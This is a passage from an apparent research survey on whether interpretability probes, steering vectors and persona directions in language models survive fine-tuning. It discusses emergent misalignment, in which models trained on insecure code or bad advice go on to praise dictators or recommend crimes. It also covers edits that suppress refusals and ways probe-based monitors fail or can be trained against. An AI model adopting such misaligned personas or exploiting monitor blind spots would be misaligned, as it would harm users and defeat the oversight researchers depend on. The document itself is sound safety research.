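After distillation, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts. But their AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, and in two of the four models it improved by more than 0.01.

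Changing the test prompts reduced the probes' performance more than fine-tuning did. Tsatsos set a second threshold at which the probes caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. With the same base models and threshold, they caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The base models' probe AUCs were also 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, much lower than on XSTest.

Much of what transfers may therefore be the probes' sensitivity to alarming language. Their lead over a text-only classifier was much smaller on OR-Bench than on XSTest (see the background section). A signal that comes partly from vocabulary should easily survive fine-tuning, since the successor receives the same words. This makes the probes' successful transfer weaker evidence that fine-tuning preserves a concept of harm.

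### Truth and knowledge that the chat model won't state

Truth probes transfer at least as well in the models tested so far. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two fine-tuned versions, an SFT model and Meta's instruction-tuned release. They computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements on five datasets and used it as a probe on a sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. The topics ranged from city locations to chemical symbols.

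On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than that model's own probe. On the SFT model, it was between 0.4 points less accurate and 2.2 points more accurate. The directions also had high cosine similarity across the three models. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

This result may show only that a direction for the model's next word survives fine-tuning, rather than a direction for truth. Each prompt gave four worked examples and then asked the model to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probe read the activation at the last token before the answer. That activation probably contains a good deal of information about which word the model is about to produce. A direction that represents the next word is likely to stay in place because both versions of the model have to give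 the same kind of answer.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* avoids this problem by using a neutral prompt that contains no request, "This document describes" followed by a name. Its probes are trained on a base model's answers and then predict those of the fine-tuned version. The questions were about countries, occupations, political figures and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested the transfer in two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B.

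For many questions about countries and occupations, probes trained before fine-tuning predicted the fine-tuned model's answers about as well as probes trained afterward. The old probes often did much worse on political figures and invented names. In many of the cases where they did poorly, the new probes did too, so there may have been little linear information to transfer. Cases where only the old probes did poorly are better evidence that fine-tuning moved the information.

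These experiments used Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by a constant shift or uniform rescaling of the predictions. A high correlation, like a high AUC, therefore doesn't show that the probe's predicted values are still correct. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the evaluation data.

### Belief probes after training on invented documents

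Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found larger changes when they fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents about a fictional AI company and its assistant. The training was meant to give the model one of four unusual traits, such as a habit of promoting itself. The researchers fitted truth probes on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 simple statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts, then ran the probes unchanged on the fine-tuned models.

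Nutter and colleagues gave these probes two tasks. One was to separate true from false statements, much as in training. The other was to score statements about whether a person, place, company or object exists. Examples included Marie Curie, Sherlock Holmes and a company the researchers made up. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four traits, after fine-tuning the chat model directly.

| Model | True or false, before | After | Real or not, before | After |
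|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.843 | 0.819 |

In Qwen, the probe went from good to poor at distinguishing real things from invented ones, but it still classified most ordinary statements correctly. A general test on true and false statements would therefore have shown little of the decline.

The probe may still have worked despite the fall, because the fine-tuned Qwen also behaved as if more invented things were real. When Nutter and colleagues asked it to complete sentences such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is", the relative probability of "real" rose from 1% to 55%, and the average for the made-up entities rose from about 6% to 60%. A probe that accurately measured what the model treats as true should have become worse at separating real from unreal. The decline on ordinary true and false statements suggests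 that the probe also deteriorated, but the two effects are hard to separate. Testing a new probe on the fine-tuned model would help, since a high AUC would show that the model still represented the distinction between real and unreal somewhere.

Llama's AUC fell only slightly, but the probe's scores changed more. Before fine-tuning, the probe gave real entities an average probability of being real that was 28.6 percentage points higher than the average for made-up ones. Afterwards, the gap was 11.1 points. Fine-tuning mostly preserved the ranking, but a threshold set between the old averages would probably have misclassified many more entities.

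Probe performance also depended on how Nutter and colleagues trained the update. In one variant, they trained a LoRA adapter on the corresponding base model and then added the finished update to the chat model's weights. With the same documents, the Qwen probe scored 0.753 on real and unreal entities, compared with 0.649 when they fine-tuned the chat model directly. In another variant, they put a fixed tag at the start of every training document so that the model could associate the new material with the tag. The AUC for true and false statements then fell only from 0.978 to 0.970. But the tagged models also showed the intended trait less, so part of the benefit may have come from weaker training. When the researchers scaled the adapter up by 50%, the AUC fell to 0.936.

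Further fine-tuning can reverse the drift. After the first stage, Nutter and colleagues trained the models to hide their traits in ordinary conversations. When they used SFT for this, the Qwen probe's AUC on real and unreal entities rose to 0.907, higher than in the unmodified model. A probe that fails at one checkpoint may therefore still work at the next.

### A probe can fail without any change to the weights

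An activation depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so a new system prompt can break a probe too. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* with Gemma 2 2B, keeping its weights frozen. The model had to mark online comments with any of five labels, such as "threat" or "insult". They improved its answers in three ways: by rewriting the instruction, by adding learned vectors to the input, and by adding learned vectors to the attention step of every layer.

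With the original instruction, linear probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a measure of how well the predicted and correct sets of labels overlap. The same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on activations from the adapted prompts. New probes trained on those activations scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the activations still encoded the information linearly.

The lowest scores probably reflect bad thresholds as well as a bad direction. About a third of the comments had no label, and the measure gives a comment full credit if the probe correctly predicts none. A probe that never predicted a label would therefore score about 0.33. A score of 0.16 suggests that the old probe assigned labels to many comments that should have had none, which would happen if its outputs had shifted upward relative to its thresholds.

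Aleksandrov and colleagues also added meaningless padding of the same length as an adapted prompt. The padding made the model worse at the task and degraded probe transfer in a similar way to the adapted prompt. At layer 18, the padded activations still had an average cosine similarity of 0.961 with the originals, or 0.845 after subtracting each condition's average activation. An old probe's failure is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything relevant to the property.

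This matters for tests of fine-tuning, because developers often change the prompt format at the same time as the weights. Tsatsos isolated the effect of the weights by giving all models plain text, but people normally use the instruction-tuned ones with a chat template. The probe's successful transfer on plain text therefore doesn't show that it would work in the chat product. In the unmodified Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues found that switching from plain statements to a chat format lowered the probe's AUC from 1.000 to between 0.966 and 0.978, depending on the system prompt. That loss is small, but about as large as some of the effects that researchers attribute to fine-tuning.

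An auditor can check whether fine-tuning or the new prompt format caused a probe to fail by running the original model with the new format. If the old probe fails there too, the format is at least partly responsible.

### Rebuilding a probe from stored examples

When fine-tuning preserves the information a probe reads but changes its direction, an auditor may be able to update the probe. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a method that rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations without losing performance on the task. The auditor can store the texts that produced those activations, along with their weights, instead of the vector. After fine-tuning, the auditor can run the same texts through the new model and apply the same weights to the new activations to get an updated direction, without any new labels.

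A two-dimensional case shows why this can work. Suppose the old direction is $w = (1,\,2)$, and two stored texts have the activations $x_1 = (2,\,3)$ and $x_2 = (1,\,1)$, so that $w = x_1 - x_2$. Fine-tuning then turns every activation by 90° and adds $(5,\,0)$, which changes $(a,\,b)$ into $(5-b,\,a)$. The two texts now have the activations $(2,\,2)$ and $(4,\,1)$, and their difference is

$$x_1' - x_2' = (-2,\,1).$$

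This is the correct new direction, turned by 90° from the old vector $(1,\,2)$. The constant shift has cancelled, and the rebuilt probe ranks all texts exactly as the old probe did before fine-tuning.

Stretching is harder to undo because a plain sum of activations transforms like a displacement, not like a probe. One remedy is to rescale each model's activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then build the sum in those coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a constant), which includes stretching.

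They found that simple transformations of this kind partly explain, in some cases, why probes transfer badly from a base model to its fine-tune. Ten examples can't repair a probe if fine-tuning shifts the activations of different prompts in unrelated ways, or if it changes how the model represents the meaning of one of the ten texts. The auditor would still need some labelled prompts to confirm that the repair worked.

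A fixed probe can also become unreliable when the training objective includes its score. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a new probe fitted after training could still read the property.

### Steering with directions from before fine-tuning

A steering vector computed before fine-tuning still works if it changes what the fine-tuned model does. The truth directions that Du and colleagues computed also meet this requirement. The researchers added each direction to the activations and measured how far it moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" or back, as a share of the largest possible change. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88 on the six datasets, and the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on each dataset.

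The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues computed the difference between each model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed each direction from the instruction-tuned model's activations on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
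|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the fine-tuned models' refusal directions was very low. Du and colleagues attribute the contrast to when each property develops. A model learns what is true mostly during pretraining, and later training leaves that representation largely unchanged. Fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so the direction that controls refusal changes.

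The base model's behaviour supports this explanation. It refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%. The direction hardly controlled these refusals even in the model it came from, so there was little effect to transfer. Adding the direction to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Adding the same vector to the SFT model raised them from 1% to 85%, so the direction did transfer at least partly to a fine-tuned model.

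The SFT model's direction worked well in the instruction-tuned model, although neither model was trained from the other. Meta made the instruction-tuned model, while the SFT model came from a different training run on the open Tulu 3 data. Two separate fine-tunes of one base model produced similar refusal directions. This suggests that both built on something already in the base model that the base model's own mean difference didn't pick out. Galichin and colleagues similarly found that the features that control refusal in the Gemma-2-2B chat model were already in the base model's dictionary.

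The low cosine may be compatible with Tsatsos's finding that the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by only 24° between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, because the two measurements differ. Tsatsos compared both models at the same layer, over the same eight tokens, on prompts with matched vocabulary. Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions of each model for the direction that worked best for steering. If the search picked different places in different models, there would be little reason to expect the vectors to align. Also, a direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts does not necessarily trigger a refusal. A base model's harmfulness probe can therefore keep working in a successor even though the base model's refusal vector is useless there.

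Du and colleagues also recorded whole activations while one model processed a true statement and inserted them into another model that was processing a false one. Activations from the base model almost always had the expected effect in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed to have it in the base model. For factual knowledge, fine-tuning seems to add new representations while leaving the old ones usable, which favours probes and steering vectors fitted before fine-tuning.

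Vectors extracted much earlier, during pretraining, can steer personality traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to continue a story about a character who had the trait and another about a character who did not. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations over the two sets of continuations.

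Working steering vectors could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model was not coherent enough to write the continuations needed for extraction. Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, as well as the versions after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects. Humour was the weakest case and barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A smaller set of experiments on another model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

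The early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 73°. They still worked, possibly because 0.3 is far above the overlap expected by chance. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the effect of a push was roughly proportional to its cosine with the mean difference. By that rule, an early vector would have about 30% of the effect of the later one at equal strength. Steering can therefore succeed even when the direction has changed a great deal, and its success doesn't show that a probe along the early vector would still be accurate.

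For the traits and the truth labels, the base model could already produce the behaviour when prompted, but it mostly did not refuse harmful requests. So a steering vector from before fine-tuning may transfer well only if the base model already showed the behaviour, though a handful of behaviours is too few to establish a rule.

### Steering built into the weights

A developer can also build a steering effect into the weights before fine-tuning the model further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how well such edits last in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two edits, one that suppressed refusals and one that shortened answers, and then trained the models further on ordinary data with either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

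The edit that suppressed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average under SFT, but only 2% under reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training pushed against the edited behaviour, which depends on both the data and the method. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily preserve more of an edit's effect than SFT in other settings.

Even where the behaviour returned, the weights did not go back to their earlier values. On average, fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the edit. The part of the update that wrote along the steering direction had a mean cosine of 0.071 with the pattern of weights that the edit had changed. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, a random pattern would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so fine-tuning tended to restore the old weights, but only very slightly.

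The two-by-two matrix from the background section, with rows $(6,\,8)$ and $(-4,\,3)$, shows how an effect can return without its old weights. Suppose an edit sets the second row to zero, so that the matrix no longer writes along $(0,\,1)$, and later training changes that row to $(3,\,4)$. The matrix then writes along $(0,\,1)$ as strongly as before. But the new row is at right angles to the old one, so by Glass and colleagues' measure, training has restored none of what the edit removed.

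The inputs that cause this output have changed completely. The original matrix wrote 5 along $(0,\,1)$ for the input $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ and nothing for $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The retrained matrix does the opposite. A probe that reads $(0,\,1)$ would activate again, but on different prompts.

Fine-tuning might also restore the behaviour through other directions. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, suggests that the models developed alternate pathways around the edit. If so, a probe along the steering direction might not detect the change when the model went back to refusing. The reported cosines aren't enough to tell which of these happened. In either case, a developer who checked only that the edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

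## Experiments that compare a read subspace with the weight updates

Glass and colleagues knew which direction their edit had removed, so they could check whether fine-tuning wrote along it again. Nadaf made a similar comparison for directions that a model already used before fine-tuning. The test case was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice can also cause emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of author is writing,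 and bad examples in one field change that representation for every field.

### A persona subspace from before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any of this training. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). Nadaf then fed that answer back to the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one that described them as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical in both passes, so any difference in their activations came from the prompt.

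Nadaf collected these differences for 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and used an SVD to find the four main directions in each field. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of that size. Writing style explains only a small part of this overlap, since a subspace built in the same way from contrasts such as formal and casual writing covered about 18% of the shared persona subspace.

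These persona directions are differences between activations, so they resemble the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ more than a probe's weight vector $w$. A probe for recklessness would also correct for noise, so its weight vector might point mostly outside the subspace. The experiments therefore test whether weight updates write along the directions in which activations shift when the persona changes, but they give weaker evidence about whether an update would change a persona probe's score.

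### Removing the subspace from the activations

For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four persona directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA. In one run, every activation $h$ at those layers lost its persona component before the next layer received it:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the layer's persona directions, scaled to length one and at right angles to one another. The projection also removed these directions from the gradients that flowed back to earlier layers. Nadaf switched it off before testing the finished model.

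A larger Qwen model rated each answer for alignment and coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. The last column of the table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the kind of bad advice it was trained to give, on questions from the same field.

| Training run | Broadly misaligned answers | Bad advice in its own field |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all seven kinds of matrix | 27.7% | 90.2% |
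| Same, persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same, random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| LoRA on the two kinds of matrix that write to the stream | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Same, persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Same, only the persona part of the weight gradient kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona subspace from the activations during training completely prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. Nadaf also pushed the original model's activations along the leading persona direction, before any bad training. A push of 30% of the activations' typical length made 45.4% of the answers misaligned, while a push of the same size in a random direction produced no misaligned answers.

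The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The 0.0% in the last column is not enough to tell which, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the broad misalignment figure, and anything that makes all the answers look well aligned lowers both. Nadaf did not test whether this model could still write a villain on request, or how well it performed on general tasks.

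Another possible explanation is that the training taught the model to give bad advice, but only when its activations had no persona component. Switching off the projection restored that component, which in the original model may push towards caution strongly enough to override what the model had learned. Testing the model with the projection still on would help distinguish these explanations.

The random subspace is a limited control because it matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the activations it contained. Since the persona directions overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character (average cosine 0.565), Nadaf repeated the run after removing that overlap. Broad misalignment was still 0.0%.

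Removing the subspace was much less effective after training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7% when Nadaf applied the projection only while a finished model generated text. Either the finished model also expresses its misalignment through other directions, or the projection is a weaker intervention at that stage.

Drake and Eberstadt, whose work Nadaf cites, applied a similar projection while training models of other sizes. The projection reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% in a LoRA run, and from 21.4% to 9.8% when they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model. The effect therefore extends beyond Nadaf's model and beyond LoRA, but it was less complete in their experiments than in Nadaf's.

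### Removing the subspace from the weight updates

For the weight experiment, Nadaf combined the persona directions from the three layers into one matrix $U$ with at most 12 columns. At every training step, Nadaf removed the persona component from the gradient of $B$, the LoRA matrix that determines where the update writes:

$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B.$$

The filter stopped the new weights from writing along the persona directions, apart from a small leak that Adam can cause. Broad misalignment was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

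The runs that produced the 0.0% and the 26.6% differed in more than whether the intervention was on activations or weights. The activation run trained adapters on all seven kinds of weight matrix, while the weight run trained only the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. The activation projection also deleted everything along the persona directions, including what the original weights wrote there, whereas the weight filter blocked only what the weight updates would have written there. Only the activation run tested a model under different conditions from those it had trained in. Nadaf therefore compares each run with its own control.

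The two results are compatible because activations can still move along the persona directions when the original weights act on altered inputs. Any such movement in the filtered run must have come almost entirely from this indirect effect. The misalignment might also have come from changes in other directions. Comparing the filtered and original models' activations along $U$ would help show which happened.

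In the last run in the table, Nadaf kept only the persona part of the gradient, and 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none for the original model. This suggests that writing along the persona directions may have some effect, although some of the misalignment may come from outside the subspace because of Adam's leak. If the gradient entries were Gaussian, about 36% of the first step's squared length would lie outside the persona subspace. The leak matters much less when the filter removes the subspace, because only a tiny part of a random leak would fall within 12 of 5,120 dimensions.

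### The updates mostly write elsewhere

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights very little along the persona directions. Nadaf measured this in three published models with emergent misalignment, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The persona component made up 0.29–0.32% of each weight update, presumably by squared length. A random 12-dimensional subspace would contain 0.23%, so the persona share was only slightly above chance.

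This is surprising, because pushes along the persona directions made the original model give harmful answers. They should also have made the bad advice in the training data more likely, which would have reduced the loss. The share may be small because many other directions also reduced the loss, including ones for the topic, wording and format of the training examples.

Nadaf then deleted the persona component from the three finished updates. The test score was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over 195 pairs of fixed answers. Fine-tuning had raised this score by about 30 nats, and deleting the persona component lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15 nats. The component made up about 0.3% of the update and accounted for 0.1–0.5% of its measured effect, roughly in proportion to the component's size.

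Editing the original model also failed to remove the persona. Nadaf blocked six of its matrices, two in each of the three layers, from writing along the persona directions. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of their squared length still lay in the blocked subspace, as one would expect if dozens of other matrices write to the same stream. A push along the persona directions was also as effective as before, which is unsurprising because the push goes directly into the stream and doesn't depend on the edited matrices. A third edit failed to separate the model's own misalignment from its ability to portray bad characters. All three edits used the same kind of projection, and Nadaf judged them by log-probabilities rather than by the answers the models wrote.

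The updates do concentrate in another subspace, the eight-dimensional one described in the section on training steps. Nadaf built it from the three published updates, and it held about a hundred times as much of a new model's update as expected by chance. Part of this concentration may reflect similar training data, because the new model and one of the published models were both trained on financial advice.

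Blocking this second subspace also did little to prevent misalignment. Almost none of the blocked update lay in the subspace, but 20.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 22.6% without the block. On the log-probability score, the block lowered misalignment by 0.54 nats, while blocking a random subspace lowered it by 0.15. The difference is small compared with the tens of nats that fine-tuning added. The block also made the model much less likely to write villains' dialogue and other deliberately bad characters. Training can evidently produce nearly the same misalignment without the output directions it would normally use most, so a subspace can contain a large share of an update without being necessary for the resulting behavior.

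### Where the persona is read and where it is written

Nadaf concludes that later layers respond strongly to the persona directions, while fine-tuning changes weights that write mainly along other directions. The evidence for the first claim is good, since removing or adding the persona component changed behaviour much more than the random controls did. The evidence for the second consists mostly of negative results. Updates hardly favour the persona directions, and blocking writes along them changes nothing.

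It is less clear how the persona subspace relates to the subspace where updates concentrate. Nadaf interprets them as two aspects of one structure but did not measure their overlap, even though both consist of directions in the same residual stream. The overlap is probably small, because the second subspace contains the strongest output directions of the three published updates, and a persona subspace that shared much of it should have held more than 0.3% of those updates.

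Fine-tuning might write along directions that do nothing by themselves, which later matrices, unchanged by fine-tuning, then turn into a persona component. This indirect route would explain how the same disposition could be read in one place and written in another. It is an inference from the algebra and from the failed attempts to block the effect, and nobody has traced the route in Nadaf's model.

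In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23, the mean difference between activations for misaligned and aligned answers. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) from the fine-tuned model into the original one, and measured how far each head's output moved the layer-23 activation toward the misalignment direction.

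A few heads accounted for much of the shift. Copying five of the 368 earlier heads reproduced about 22% of it in the medical model, 48% in the financial one and 52% in the sports one. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

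These heads could be part of an indirect route, but Haseeb and Tahir did not separate the effects of new weights from those of altered inputs. LoRA changed both the matrices that produce a head's result and the output matrix that writes it to the stream, so copying the head's whole output combines the two effects. Copying only the altered result and keeping the original output matrix would show how much movement still occurs without the change to that matrix. Finding out whether the result changed because of the head's own new weights or because of earlier layers would also require restoring the head's other matrices.

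### What the first training step predicts

The section on training steps describes a comparison of first training steps with the gradient of the log-probability score. Nadaf also used this comparison to predict, for each question, how far the first Adam step would move the score toward the misaligned answer.

The first step on insecure code had a slightly stronger predicted effect than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. The difference was about 7% of their common level and was positive for 69% of the 75 questions. So the framing of the code in the training data already affected the gradient at the first step.

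Nadaf then trained models on both datasets for up to 375 steps. Across questions, the first-step prediction, made from a single gradient, had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the score moved. This correlation is less informative than it appears because, for insecure code, almost all the movement happened at the start. The average score had moved by 37.4 nats after 20 steps and by only 39.5 after 375.

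The correlation also helps identify which questions' scores will change, but it doesn't show which dataset causes misalignment. The first-step prediction from one dataset forecast the other dataset's results almost as well. Some questions may have answers whose probabilities change easily. Length could also contribute, since each score sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so the scores of longer answers can change more. When Nadaf had the trained models write their own answers, the insecure-code models were misaligned in 1.8–5.2% of cases and the educational ones in 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of what the gradient comparison suggested.

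The finished updates of the three published models were much less aligned with the gradient than the first step on insecure code was, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.004 compared with 0.019. A first-order test might therefore work for the beginning of training but describe the finished update poorly. A test that uses a probe's score could have the same problem.

### Do safety updates have their own subspace?

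In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) started from the weights rather than from directions in the activations, as Nadaf did. They asked whether safety training changes the weights along directions that other training doesn't use. If so, a developer could protect those directions during later fine-tuning without losing anything useful.

They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each one, they took the difference between the base model's weights and those of its aligned chat version, and used an SVD to find that update's main output directions. They also made a purer safety update by training the base model only on safe answers. Next they fine-tuned the aligned and safety-trained models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new update lay in the candidate safety subspace:

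$$\frac{\|P_k\,\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2},$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the subspace's $k$ main directions. The share grew in proportion to $k$ for both maths and harmful training, and random subspaces gave the same result. By this measure, harmful training did not target the directions that safety training had changed most.

Those directions nevertheless had more influence than random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and kept only part of each update. The table shows the results of keeping the component along half of the possible output directions. The harm score runs from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

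| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths accuracy | Harm score | Qwen2.5-7B, maths accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Along random directions | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Along the alignment update's main directions | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| All of it | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.81 | 1.96 |

In the smaller model, the alignment directions increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are generally influential rather than specific to safety. They write in their abstract that directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour, although these experiments compare useful training with harmful training. In the larger model, the alignment directions increased harmfulness more than random ones did but gave no advantage in maths. Accuracy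 had little room to rise, so this is only a weak exception.

When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the alignment directions from the mixed updates, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. The removal therefore didn't make the models selectively safer, and a developer who filtered updates this way would lose some of the useful training along with the harm.

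They also compared the main output directions of the different updates. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. If the alignment and harmful updates had both acted on a common safety subspace, they should have been especially similar, but they were not. The maths and harmful updates were the most similar pair, perhaps partly because both started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's own training.

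These tests project only the output side of each update. An update activated by harmful requests could write along the same direction as a maths update activated by different inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues would count this as an overlap even if the two updates never affected the same prompts. Their results are therefore evidence against a separate set of safety output directions, but not against separate input-to-output routes.

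Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the activations for maths prompts with those for two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with maths. They take this as evidence that safety isn't linearly separable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, safe and unsafe prompts have the same covariance, so their main directions overlap completely, yet the Fisher discriminant separates them with an AUC of 0.9995. For a probe to work, the class averages must differ along some direction where the noise is small, and the overlap between the main directions gives almost no information about that. Tsatsos's results from testing harmfulness probes are compatible with these measurements.

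Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about protecting safety. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, they found that gradients for preserving safe behaviour lie in a low-dimensional subspace, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more dimensions and often point partly against the safety gradients. Their method removes the conflicting part at each training step. They report that it preserved task performance and nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data was harmful.

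The two papers define a safety direction differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues used the largest directions of a finished alignment update and removed the whole component along them. Zhang and colleagues used the gradient of the safety loss, which measures how the current weights affect safety, and removed only changes that would make safety worse. A finished alignment update also includes everything else the developer trained the model to do, so its largest directions may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

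## Forecasting a fine-tune's effects from measurements made beforehand

Zhang and colleagues compute safety gradients from only the current weights and some examples, so a developer can compute the first one before fine-tuning starts. If such measurements predict the effects of fine-tuning, developers could remove harmful training examples in advance, and auditors would know when to expect an old probe to fail.

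A forecast can have three different targets:

- **Behaviour**, such as how often the model will give unsafe advice.
- **Movement along a chosen direction**, such as a probe's $w$ or a persona vector.
- **The whole activation change**, in every direction and for every prompt.

Someone who knew the whole change in activations at every layer could work out the change in behaviour and the change along any one direction. A forecast of behaviour is much less informative about any one direction, because different changes in activations can produce the same behaviour. In Nadaf's experiments, blocking writes along a subspace barely changed how often the model gave misaligned answers.

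### Projecting training examples onto a concept vector

The simplest method runs each training example through the base model and measures how strongly it activates a concept. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the score is

$$v\cdot a(x,y),$$

where $a$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ is a concept vector, such as the mean difference between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. *Concept Influence* calls this the vector filter. It needs a vector that still means the same thing after training, and the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted during pretraining did still steer the finished model.

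The vector filter gives a high score to any text that activates the concept, even if the model would have written the same text anyway and has nothing to learn from it. The projection difference corrects for this by subtracting the score of the model's own answer $y'$:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

Both scores can only detect traits that someone thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) projected pairs of training corpora onto eight persona directions in Qwen3.6-27B, so it would have missed a problem that none of the eight captured. The corpora in each pair taught the same false fact in different ways. Only the sycophancy direction separated them for all seven facts, and it was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

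In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare the sparse-autoencoder features of preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset. They treat each feature that differs significantly as a hypothesis about what training will teach, so they don't have to choose traits in advance. This helped them find that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak. These forecasts are about behaviour, and someone still has to test each hypothesis.

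### Comparing gradients

The second method applies the gradient test from the section on training steps to one training example at a time. To first order, a gradient step on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes a concept score $s$ by

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta s\cdot\nabla_\theta L_i,$$

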